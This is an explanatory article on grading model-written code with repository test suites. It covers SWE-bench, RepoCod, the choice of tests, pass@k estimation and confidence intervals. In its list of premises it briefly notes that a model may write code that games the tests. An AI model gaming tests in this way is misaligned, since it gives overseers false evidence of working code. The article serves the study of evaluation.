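# Grading Language-Model Code with Repository Test Suites

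## How repository tests grade a model-written function

A common way to compare language models at coding is to test their code inside real software projects, using the automated tests that programmers already run on their own work. The grader puts a model's code into a project and runs the project's tests. The code passes if every test that counts for the task succeeds. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks on which its code passes.

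The project's repository holds its source files and the history of changes to them. Much of the research uses repositories written in Python, where tests are commonly run with unittest, which comes with Python, or pytest, a separate package.

### Three tests for one function

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls another piece of code with a known input and checks the result. The check is an assertion, a statement that something is true. If the assertion is false, Python raises an exception, which signals an error, and the test fails. A test suite is the set of automated tests that a grader runs on a piece of code.

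Suppose a repository contains a function, `clamp`, that forces a number into a range:

```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    """Return x, limited to the range from lo to hi."""
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

The line in triple quotes is a docstring, a description for human readers. The project's developers have also written three tests, one for a number below the range 0 to 10, one for a number inside it and one for a number above it:

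```python
from ranges import clamp

def test_below():
    assert clamp(-1, 0, 10) == 0

def test_inside():
    assert clamp(5, 0, 10) == 5

def test_above():
    assert clamp(11, 0, 10) == 10
```

To turn this into a task for a model, the grader deletes the last line of `clamp` and keeps the rest. `clamp` is now the target function, and the deleted line is the reference solution. The model receives the function's name, arguments and docstring. Together these form the specification, which is everything the model is told about what the code must do. At this point all three tests fail, because a Python function containing only a docstring returns `None`.

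Say the model fills the gap with `return max(x, lo)`. That line respects the lower limit and ignores the upper one. The grader puts it into the file and runs pytest, which prints something like this:

```
test_clamp.py ..F                                          [100%]

=========================== FAILURES ============================
__________________________ test_above ___________________________

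    def test_above():
>       assert clamp(11, 0, 10) == 10
E       assert 11 == 10
E        +  where 11 = clamp(11, 0, 10)

test_clamp.py:10: AssertionError
==================== short test summary info ====================
FAILED test_clamp.py::test_above - assert 11 == 10
================== 1 failed, 2 passed in 0.02s ==================
```

Each dot is a passing test, and the F is a failing one. Below them, pytest shows the assertion that failed and the value it found, 11 instead of the expected 10. If the model had written the original line, or any other line that behaves the same on these inputs, the output would have been three dots and "3 passed".

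pytest finds tests by name. According to its *Good Integration Practices*, it looks for files that match `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, and inside them for functions that start with `test` and classes that start with `Test`. Python's *unittest* documentation gives slightly different rules. The default file pattern is `test*.py`, and each test is a method in a class built on `TestCase`, which supplies its own assertions, such as `self.assertEqual(clamp(11, 0, 10), 10)`. pytest also runs unittest-style tests, so a grader can often use it on projects that never adopted it.

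### From test outcomes to one verdict

Tests can have outcomes besides success and failure. Developers can tell either tool to skip a test, for example on Windows, or can mark a test as an expected failure because it exposes a bug they have not fixed yet. The tools also differ in what they count as a failure and what they count as an error.

| Outcome | unittest | pytest | Does the run as a whole fail? |
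|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | The test ends without an exception | Same | No |
| Failure | An assertion is false | Any exception in the test itself | Yes |
| Error | Any other exception | An exception in the preparation or clean-up around the test, or a test file that does not load | Yes |
| Skipped | The test does not run, by the developers' choice | Same | No |
| Expected failure | A test with that mark fails | Same | No |
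| Unexpected success | A test with that mark succeeds | Same | In unittest yes, in pytest only under a "strict" setting |

If the model misspells `min` as `mim`, every call to `clamp` crashes, and unittest reports three errors while pytest reports three failures. This difference doesn't affect the grade because neither counts as success. The outcome in the bottom row can be more harmful. Suppose the repository's own `clamp` ignored its upper limit, and the developers had marked `test_above` as an expected failure. If a model then writes a correct body, the test succeeds and unittest reports the whole run as unsuccessful.

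A grading script has to reduce all this to yes or no. The simplest way is to read the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends. pytest's *Exit codes* page lists seven: 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed, 5 that pytest found no tests, and the others cover interruptions, internal errors, wrong usage and too many warnings. unittest uses 0, 1 and 5 in much the same way. But a run can also end in 0 when the test that mattered was skipped, because skips and expected failures are meant to keep a suite "green", as pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* puts it.

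The safer way is to read each test's status from the log by name and compare the results with a list of tests that must pass. A required test missing from the log then counts as a failure. The exit code can still work if the run contains exactly the right tests. *SWE-Factory* (2025), an automatic system for building benchmarks in four programming languages, uses exit codes, and its verdicts agreed with manual inspection in every case.

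Either way, a function gets credit only if it passes every test. The attempt that ignored the upper limit passed two of the three tests but scores zero. Partial credit might seem less harsh, but it would also be odd, because a body that just reads `return x` does no clamping and would still get a third of the marks for passing the middle test.

### Why graders stopped comparing text

An alternative to running repository tests is to compare the model's code with the reference solution as text. Researchers did this for years, usually with BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts how many short runs of words a candidate shares with a reference and penalises candidates that are too short.

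Code suits such a score badly. Two `if` statements can do the work of `clamp` and share hardly a word with `return max(lo, min(x, hi))`. Meanwhile `return max(lo, min(x, lo))` differs from the reference by a single word and returns the lower limit for every input. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, gave a case of their own, a function that should return the mean of a list and returns the wrong variable instead. It still scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU. Their remedy was a weighted sum of four scores:

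CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU_weight is BLEU with more weight on the language's reserved words. Match_ast is the share of the reference's grammatical structure that reappears in the candidate, and Match_df is the same measure for the paths by which values pass from one variable to another. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of such metrics, gives the weights as 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Match_df does detect the wrong variable in the mean example. On three tasks, CodeBLEU matched programmers' ratings more closely than BLEU did.

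CodeBLEU still measures how closely code resembles a reference solution, so it can score an incorrect line above a correct one. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a correct line scores 58.06 because the model chose a different name for a loop variable, while an incorrect line with one wrong number scores 76.86.

The lasting shift to grading by tests came with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem gives the model a function's first line and docstring, and an average of 7.7 tests determine whether the body it writes is correct. Some researchers working on code translation had already graded by tests. Chen and colleagues argued that everyone should, because comparing text cannot account for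 all the different programs that do the same thing, and because developers themselves judge code by its tests. They also compared BLEU scores with test results. On the four problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped too much for BLEU to separate them.

Graders have mostly accepted the drawbacks of running code. Ren and colleagues objected that it requires computing power and a separate set-up for each language. Executing a program that nobody has read is also risky, so Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host machine and the network.

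### Filling in a function, fixing an issue

HumanEval's problems are self-contained, unlike most real code. Liang and colleagues cite a count across 500 repositories in which only 27% of functions did not depend on other code in their project. Repository benchmarks include this surrounding code and come in two main formats.

RepoCod, a benchmark built by Liang and colleagues, uses the format of the `clamp` example. It has 980 target functions from 11 popular Python projects. The model gets the function's first line, its docstring and material from the repository, with the function's body removed. The grader inserts the model's answer and runs the developers' tests that exercise that function, 313.5 on average. If any test fails, the answer is rejected. When RepoCod came out, models that solved about 90% of HumanEval's problems solved below 30% of RepoCod's.

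The other format starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed by a user on the code-hosting site GitHub. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories, each with the code change the developers made to resolve it. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before that change. It has to find the right place to edit among some 3,000 files and produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The developers' patch, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution and changes about 33 lines on average.

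`clamp` can illustrate this format too. Suppose the repository contains the faulty version, `return max(x, lo)`, and a user complains that `clamp(11, 0, 10)` returns 11. A developer repairs the line and adds `test_above` to the two existing tests. `test_above` fails before the repair and passes after it, so it is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the issue is fixed. The other two tests pass both before and after, so they are pass-to-pass tests, which check that the repair has broken nothing else. A model that changes the line to `return min(x, hi)` fixes the reported problem but breaks `test_below`, because the function now returns -1 when `x` is -1.

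Jimenez and colleagues describe the grading of a patch step by step:

1. Reset the repository to its state before the developers' change, and install it in an environment that suits that version.
2. Add the developers' new tests.
3. Apply the model's patch. If it does not fit, try to repair its formatting and apply it again.
4. Run the test files that the developers had changed, and read the status of each test from the log.
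5. Declare the task solved if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed.

A patch that cannot be applied scores zero. Tests that fail even with the gold patch, the developers' own fix, do not count, so the model does not have to repair faults that the developers left alone. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model never sees the tests and must work from the issue and the code. Grading is as strict as it is for single functions. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which used the official SWE-bench grading service, counts a partial repair the same as no patch.

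The number of tests used to grade a solution varies considerably between tasks. SWE-bench tasks have an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, but a few tasks with very many tests raise that average, and only 40% of tasks have two or more. In the other 60%, a single test determines whether the model fixed the issue, while a median of 51 further tests check whether the change broke anything else. Those further tests come from the test files that the developers changed, so damage elsewhere in the repository can go undetected.

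In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for faults, was 80.9%. The format has also spread. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java and other languages, a version whose issues contain images, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks.

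### From "it passed" to "it is correct"

A grading run shows that certain tests passed on that run. People want to know whether the code is correct, and usually also whether the model can write similar code. Answering those questions from the test results requires five premises.

1. *The tests execute the new code.* This can fail in a dull way. If the computer has another copy of the package installed, the tests may import `clamp` from there and never touch the model's version, a mix-up that Python's documentation warns about. More often the tests run some of the new lines and miss others, which is what coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests execute, is meant to measure.
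2. *The tests would fail if the new code behaved wrongly.* The body `return max(0, min(x, 10))` ignores both limits that the caller supplies. It passes all three tests, because all three happen to use the range 0 to 10. Ask it for `clamp(7, 0, 5)` and it returns 7.
3. *The result repeats.* `clamp` gives the same answer every time. A test that depends on the clock or on a network connection may succeed today and fail tomorrow on identical code.
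4. *The code came from solving the task.* A model may have met this very repository in its training data and recalled the line, or it may have written code that games the tests. A recalled line can be perfectly correct, but it is poor evidence about the next function.
5. *The tested behaviour is what matters.* Three assertions about return values have no bearing on how fast the function runs or whether a colleague could maintain it.

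Each fail-to-pass test failed on the code before the repair, which is some evidence that these tests run the relevant code and can detect faults in it. It does not show that they would fail on a different incorrect version.

A failure shows that a function is wrong only if the result is repeatable and the tests check only what the task asked for. The docstring of `clamp` doesn't say what should happen when `lo` is larger than `hi`. A fourth test that required an exception in that case would reject the reference solution, along with most sensible answers. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated one form of this problem, in which tests call a function that exists only in the gold patch, under a name no model could be expected to guess. They dropped tasks whose logs showed the resulting import errors, but missed at least one. OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, in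 which the issue asks for type hints to appear in class diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A model could solve the reported problem, choose another name, and fail on the import before any assertion in that file ran.

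## Choosing the functions and the tests

SWE-bench can draw on tests that developers already wrote, because those who fix an issue often write tests for the fix at the same time. Anyone building a benchmark of single functions starts without such ready-made pairs, and has to pick the functions, find or write tests for each one, and get the whole project running on a new machine. Those choices largely determine what a pass on the benchmark can mean.

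### Getting the project to run

An established project may need a particular version of Python and dozens of other packages, some in versions that no longer install easily. Benchmark builders usually set up this environment once and save it with Docker, which packages software and its dependencies in an isolated container. *TDD-Agent* (2026) uses eight Python repositories, each in its own container with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. The original test suite had to run there before any model's code did, because otherwise a missing package could make every answer look wrong. A run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure, so the choice of machine can also affect a grade.

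Builders also have to choose a version of the project. Deleting one function's body leaves everything else in place, including later code that shows how the developers use the function. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026), in *OPENCLASSGEN*, describe the HumanEvo benchmark, which restores each repository to its state just before the developers wrote the target function. Evaluations that skip this step inflate models' scores by 10 to 61%.

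### How RepoCod finds its tests

RepoCod, the benchmark of 980 functions from 11 projects, uses tests that the projects' developers had already written, so Liang and colleagues had to work out which tests belong to which function. File names help only a little. A file called `test_ranges.py` probably tests `ranges.py`, but Python doesn't enforce this naming convention.

They start with the tests that pytest finds by name. Next comes static analysis, in which a program reads the code without running it and notes which functions each test calls. Suppose the repository that contains `clamp` also contains this:

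```python
def brightness(level):
    return clamp(level, 0, 255)

def test_brightness():
    assert brightness(300) >= 0
```

`test_brightness` exercises `clamp` without mentioning it, through a chain of calls that static analysis can follow. But a Python program can also choose which function to call while it is running, for instance by looking one up in a dictionary, and static analysis may then miss the connection. So Liang and colleagues also run the tests under `trace`, a module that comes with Python and records what a program executes.

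The last step is to replace the body of one function with code that always fails, such as `assert False`, and run the tests again. Any test that passed before and fails now depends on that function, so it counts as relevant. For example, if `clamp` is replaced, its own three tests and `test_brightness` fail. A test of an unrelated function still passes, so it is excluded.

This selection reduces the number of tests per function from 17,974 to about 314. The total run time for the 980 functions falls from 216.9 hours to 22.6, or from about 13 minutes per function to 83 seconds. The figure of 314 makes the suites sound more varied than they are, because pytest can run one test function on a list of inputs, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *TENET* that the count treats each input as a separate test. The average is 68 if each test function is counted once.

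The forced failure also addresses a criticism of RepoEval, a 2023 benchmark that ran repositories' existing tests on functions that a model had completed. *A Review of Repository Level Prompting for LLMs* (2023) objected that RepoEval did not compare test results before and after the change, so it was unclear how far the tests covered the new code.

But a test can reach a function without checking its result. If the function's body is `assert False`, a test will usually fail just by reaching it, as `test_brightness` does. The same test passes with the earlier faulty body, `return max(x, lo)`, because 300 is at least 0.

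RepoCod contains a real example of this in its tasks from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The function `log_loss` measures how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from the true answers. One of its tests, which Hu and colleagues reproduce, passes in three predictions and asserts only that the result is a finite number. On its own, that test would accept a function body of `return 0.0`. Other tests reach `log_loss` indirectly, through a function called `backprop`, and whether they would detect a wrong value depends on what they assert. All of RepoCod's 314 tests per function would fail if the function crashed, but it is unknown how many would fail if it returned the wrong answer.

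### RepoCod scores since 2024

RepoCod's official leaderboard, on Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* page, lists GPT-4o first, at 27.35%, but this ranking is out of date. Hu and colleagues tested newer models in 2025. In *ProjAgent*, Chen, Imani and Ahmed (2026) tested a small open model with a new way of finding useful code in the repository.

| Year | Model | Software around the model | Tests shown to it | Pass rate |
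|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Retrieval by shared words | None | 27.35% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | TENET | None | 29.90% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | TENET | Up to three | 49.18% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | RepoCoder | Three | 26.22% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-Agent | Three | 59.59% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | TENET | Up to three | 69.08% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | ProjAgent | None | 41.14% |

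The scores in the table depend on the setup as well as the model, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of models. TENET, the system that Hu and colleagues built, is given a few of the function's tests and can revise its code until they pass. DeepSeek-V3 scores 19 points lower without the tests and revisions. The surrounding software makes an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 26% with RepoCoder, which fetches similar code and tries again, and 69% with TENET, which can search the repository and step through its code with a debugger. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores only 14.98% when its context comes from the target function's own file. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores don't show what current models can do on RepoCod.

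RepoEval, the older benchmark, leaves less room for improvement. In *TDD-Agent*, a DeepSeek model solves 39.34% of RepoEval's function tasks when it sees only the surrounding file, and 90.77% with the full system.

### Tests from people and from models

RepoCod's method works only where developers have written tests. Other benchmarks fill the gaps in various ways, and each way has its own weakness.

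*CoderEval* (2023) took functions from open-source projects, matched them to existing tests by static analysis, and added handwritten tests. It has 230 Python tasks from 43 projects and 230 Java tasks from 10, according to *TICoder* (2026), which still uses it. A person writing tests can check the behavior the docstring describes, including cases the developers didn't think to test. This takes a lot of work, though, and static matching can miss tests that call a function indirectly. Handmade data also contains errors. *RepoScope* (2025) could use only 207 of the Python tasks because the others gave the wrong file for the target function.

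DevEval is larger, with 1,825 Python tasks, and grades them with the projects' own tests. According to *GraphCodeAgent* (2025), thirteen developers annotated the tasks with a written requirement, the reference solution and the other code it depends on. Nobody has to write the projects' tests for the benchmark, and they reflect what the maintainers cared about, but they work only if the project's environment does. *RepoScope* removed tasks whose reference solutions failed their own tests, along with tasks that had wrong line numbers, and kept 1,742. Two papers that report a pass rate "on DevEval" may therefore have graded different sets of tasks.

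A third option is to let a language model write the tests, as the benchmark RepoExec does. This takes little work and allows the benchmark to include functions that developers never tested. *Codev-Bench* (2024) reports that tests written by GPT-4 tend to be unstable and often miss how parts of a repository fit together. If the model misreads the function, its tests will check for the wrong output. A benchmark builder can catch many such mistakes by running the tests on the reference solution and discarding those that fail. Weak tests are harder to catch because they also pass on the reference solution. RepoExec requires the tests to execute at least 40% of a function's lines, so a ten-line function can qualify even if six of its lines never run.

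More recent work combines existing tests with model-written ones. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026) measures how much of the target code the existing tests execute, adds model-written tests where the share is low, and then confirms that every reference solution passes.

### Using the original function as the answer key

Knowing the right output is often the hard part of writing a test. *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping the original function and comparing its output with the new function's. The model that writes the tests has to supply only inputs and any files or settings the function needs. For `clamp`, a test might read `assert clamp(7, 0, 5) == ref_clamp(7, 0, 5)`, so the model doesn't have to work out that the answer is 5.

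Jain and colleagues check each set of tests by comparing the original function with itself, and keep the set only if everything passes. For functions that depend only on code in their own file, 52% of the sets GPT-4 Turbo wrote were valid, compared with 35% when the model also had to predict the outputs. For functions that use other files, the gain from not having to predict outputs was much smaller, 35% against 31%, because most of the difficulty there is creating the right inputs.

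A quarter of the errors in the invalid sets were mismatches, in which the same function appeared to give two different results. Python treats two separately created objects as unequal, even if their contents are identical, unless their class defines equality differently. When the class doesn't, the test has to compare the contents piece by piece instead of using a plain `==`.

The drawback of this method is that it treats whatever the original does as correct, including bugs and accidental behavior. For example, the docstring of `clamp` doesn't say what to return when `lo` is larger than `hi`. The reference solution, `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, returns `lo` in that case. A model might just as reasonably write `min(hi, max(x, lo))`, which returns `hi`. The two agree whenever `lo` is not larger than `hi`, but the second will fail a generated test that calls `clamp(5, 10, 0)`.

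In *REPOST*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of comparison without installing the repository. They copy the target function and the code it calls into a separate script, and install only the packages that this script needs. GPT-4o assembles the script and writes stand-ins for anything external. In one of their examples, a function sends a prompt to an online service, and the stand-in returns the prompt with "mock_" in front of it. A test can then confirm that the function passes on the right text, but not that the real service would accept the request or that the new code works with the rest of the project.

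In exchange, the method yields many more functions. It produced a training set of 7,415 functions from 824 repositories, while R2E's method produced 744 from the same repositories. Xie and colleagues also set a higher standard for the tests than RepoExec does. In their evaluation set of 296 functions, the tests must execute every branch, meaning both outcomes of each decision in the code. A test with no assertions can do this, so they also require at least three assertions and have GPT-4o judge whether the tests verify the function. Three graduate students checked its judgement on 20 examples. They agreed with it on nine of the ten test sets it had accepted, but thought four of the ten it had rejected were fine. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the filter errs on the strict side.

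### Generating tests by search

Rahman and colleagues work on a different scale, with 324,843 Python classes from 2,970 projects in their OpenClassGen collection. A class is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it, and the model has to write the whole class from its outline. They give two reasons for not using the projects' own tests: running them would mean installing thousands of projects, some no longer maintained, and it would be hard to tell whether a test failed because the model made a mistake or because a package was missing.

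For a sample of 300 classes, they instead used Pynguin, a program that generates tests with an evolutionary algorithm and without the need for a person or a language model. It produces sequences of calls, varies and recombines them, and favours those that execute more of the code. RealClassEval, an earlier benchmark of 400 classes, also takes its tests from Pynguin.

Pynguin's tests record what existing code does, which may not be what the class is supposed to do, so their value depends on which code they were recorded from. Tests recorded from the human-written class compare the model's work with the original, much as R2E does, whereas tests recorded from the model's own class would largely confirm whatever the model wrote. Rahman and colleagues say that Pynguin generated its tests against the model's code, but they measured the tests' coverage on the human-written classes, so it is somewhat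 unclear what a success means here.

The models passed 33% of these tests on average. This is a share of tests, not tasks, so it isn't comparable with RepoCod's pass rates. Rahman and colleagues treat it as a conservative lower bound on correctness, partly because the tests left 42% of the branches unexecuted. That reasoning looks doubtful because tests cannot find faults in code they never run, so unexecuted branches usually make a score too high.

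### What kind of code gets graded

Each selection requirement reduces the number of usable functions. Jain and colleagues began with repositories that had a file with installation instructions and at least 40 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They installed 429, some partly by hand. They then dropped functions that had no docstring, called nothing else in their repository, or needed graphics processors or cloud services. That left 9,825 candidates, and the finished benchmark has 246. Xie and colleagues required neither stars nor installation files, but still cut 1,043 functions to 296 for their evaluation set.

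*CodeBenchGen* (2024) argues that this sort of filtering biases benchmarks, because requiring repositories to have tests or installation files excludes less mature projects by less experienced programmers. This is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how unusual the remaining code is, or whether it makes the tasks easier or harder.

Rahman and colleagues found that about 20% of the classes they studied were fully documented, 44% partly, and 36% not at all. Their projects had passed a quality filter, which required at least one release and two contributors and excluded projects with an unusual proportion of comments, so Python code in general is probably less well documented. A benchmark that requires docstrings therefore gives the model help it would often lack in practice. Jain and colleagues go further and use a model to rewrite the docstrings more clearly.

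A docstring doesn't always give enough information to write the function. For example, scikit-learn's developers wanted `log_loss` to accept a single probability per example when there are only two classes, but its docstring doesn't mention this. Hu and colleagues show an otherwise sensible solution that fails for that reason. Xie and colleagues gave 27 of their functions to computer science students, who solved 81.5% of them. One cause of the failures was that the students could not fully infer a function's purpose from the material provided.

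Judging by length, however, RepoCod's functions are probably harder than ordinary ones. Its reference solutions average 331.6 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, compared with 127.2 in R2E and 102.7 in the evaluation set of Xie and colleagues, who sampled repositories at random. The counts may not use identical tokens, but that would hardly explain a difference this large. The functions that Xie and colleagues selected look typical in at least one way, since about 26% of them don't depend on other code in their project, compared with an estimated 27% across GitHub.

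The choice of projects may matter as much as any of this. Using DeepSeek-V3 and three tests, TENET solved 72% of RepoCod's tasks from Flask, a package for building websites, and 31% of those from pylint. Both are popular, well-tested Python projects. The same model could score noticeably differently on a benchmark drawn from eleven other projects.

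## Pass rates and their error

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may write a correct `clamp` on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. To score a model, a grader has to decide how many attempts to allow per task and what counts as success. The score's margin of error is often wider than the gap between the scores of the models being compared.

### One attempt or several

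Pass@1 is the estimated chance that one attempt at a task passes, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts does. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each task and see whether any of them passes, but the result then varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, counted the number c that passed, and worked out how smaller groups of attempts would have done:

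pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. Say a model makes 10 attempts at `clamp` and 3 pass. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 21 of those groups contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The counting formula is unbiased. If p is the model's true chance of passing, any particular group of five independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the share of groups that fail completely is also (1 − p)⁵ on average. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, uses the observed success rate of 0.3 and gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives results that are too low on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the result less than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

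With a large k, pass@k shows whether a model can find a solution at all. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues built, solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems in one attempt and 70.2% in 100. One of the problems they print had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, or about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Pass@100 is useful if a trustworthy test suite is available to pick out the correct solution, but someone who has to take the first answer needs pass@1.

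The gap between pass@1 and pass@100 is hard to close without the tests. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of the problems when its answer was picked from 100 attempts using the tests, but 44.5% when its answer was the attempt it had rated most probable. The best temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, can also differ between the two measures. For one small model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

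Reliability is better measured by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass, than by pass@k, the chance that at least one does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both for issue fixes. DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. It therefore fixed more than half of the issues it could solve within five attempts only some of the time.

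### Every test or a share of them

A grader could award the share of tests that pass, as Rahman and colleagues do for classes, instead of requiring every test to pass. APPS, a 2021 set of coding problems, came with both measures. Its creators added the share of tests only to get a less noisy number, because models solved so few problems outright. Chen and colleagues leave that measure out of their own results.

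The share of tests passed and the share of tasks passed completely can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model writes code that passes nine of ten tests in every task. It scores 90% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Another model solves half of the tasks perfectly and writes code that crashes on the rest, so it scores 50% on both.

For issue fixes, the share of tests passed is nearly useless as a score. On a SWE-bench task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, an empty patch would score 98% without fixing anything. The share also depends on how the developers divided up their tests, since a test that pytest runs on a hundred inputs would count a hundred times as much as a test with one.

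In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), two ways of running Haiku, a small Anthropic model, swapped rank when a task counted as solved only if every test passed. The one that had been behind solved 21 of 55 tasks, and the other solved 16. The paper attributes the difference to noise, which is reasonable with so few tasks.

### Confidence intervals

If a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, its pass rate is 80%, but another 500 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is then

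SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. In the example this gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. The interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

| Benchmark | Tasks | 95% interval at a 50% pass rate | At an 80% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | ± 7.7 points | ± 6.1 points |
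| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ± 4.4 | ± 3.5 |
| RepoCod | 980 | ± 3.1 | ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | ± 2.0 | ± 1.6 |

These intervals are probably too narrow for repository benchmarks, because tasks from the same project resemble each other. TENET's results on RepoCod, for example, were far better for Flask than for pylint. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores in the same group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error. RepoCod has only 11 projects, so even a corrected interval would be rough.

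The other source of uncertainty is the model's randomness. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the variation between attempts at the same task. Making K attempts per task divides the second part by K but does not change the first. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, four attempts per task halve the variance. For 500 tasks, that would reduce the interval from ± 4.4 points to ± 3.1, and more attempts could not bring it below ± 2.5.

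Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that lets a model read files, run commands and see the results), and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although the set-up stayed the same.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the randomness, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a word. In one Django task at temperature 0, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue. A temperature of 0 can also change what the benchmark measures.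 In one scaffold, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Most papers report a single run. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

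Repeated runs are enough to find out which of two models is better at these 500 tasks. A company that wants to know which model will do better on its own code also has to account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, overlapping confidence intervals don't settle whether one is better. Both will solve most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so the informative tasks are those that only one solves. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference task by task, which usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing the two averages.

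*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied a paired test of this kind to the public SWE-bench results as of July 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Among the top thirty, the test found no significant difference between any entry and the one ranked just below it. Neighbouring entries' totals typically differed by one task, although their outcomes differed on about 61. With 61 such tasks, one entry would have to solve about 17 more than the other (3.4 percentage points) for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

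Entries are easier to separate when there are more tasks and when their abilities vary more widely. On the full 2,294-task benchmark, where entries ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. On Verified, the top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them. Two entries that the test cannot separate there may still differ in ability; 500 tasks are too few to tell.

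### The same model in another set-up

Repeated runs of one set-up don't measure how the model would do in a different one. On Verified, Liu and colleagues found entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks. That is a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the entire top thirty. Different teams submitted these entries at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole range. The best scaffold for one model was not always the best for another, so a reader can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed number of points.

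*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares scaffolds more directly. CAIS ran several models in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and reran the OpenAI models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
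| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 6 points higher than GPT-5.4 when both use the Terminus-2 scaffold, but 4 points lower in the developers' own figures. Neither comparison is wrong. A shared scaffold keeps conditions equal but may suit one model better, while the developers' figures show each model in a set-up its developer chose.

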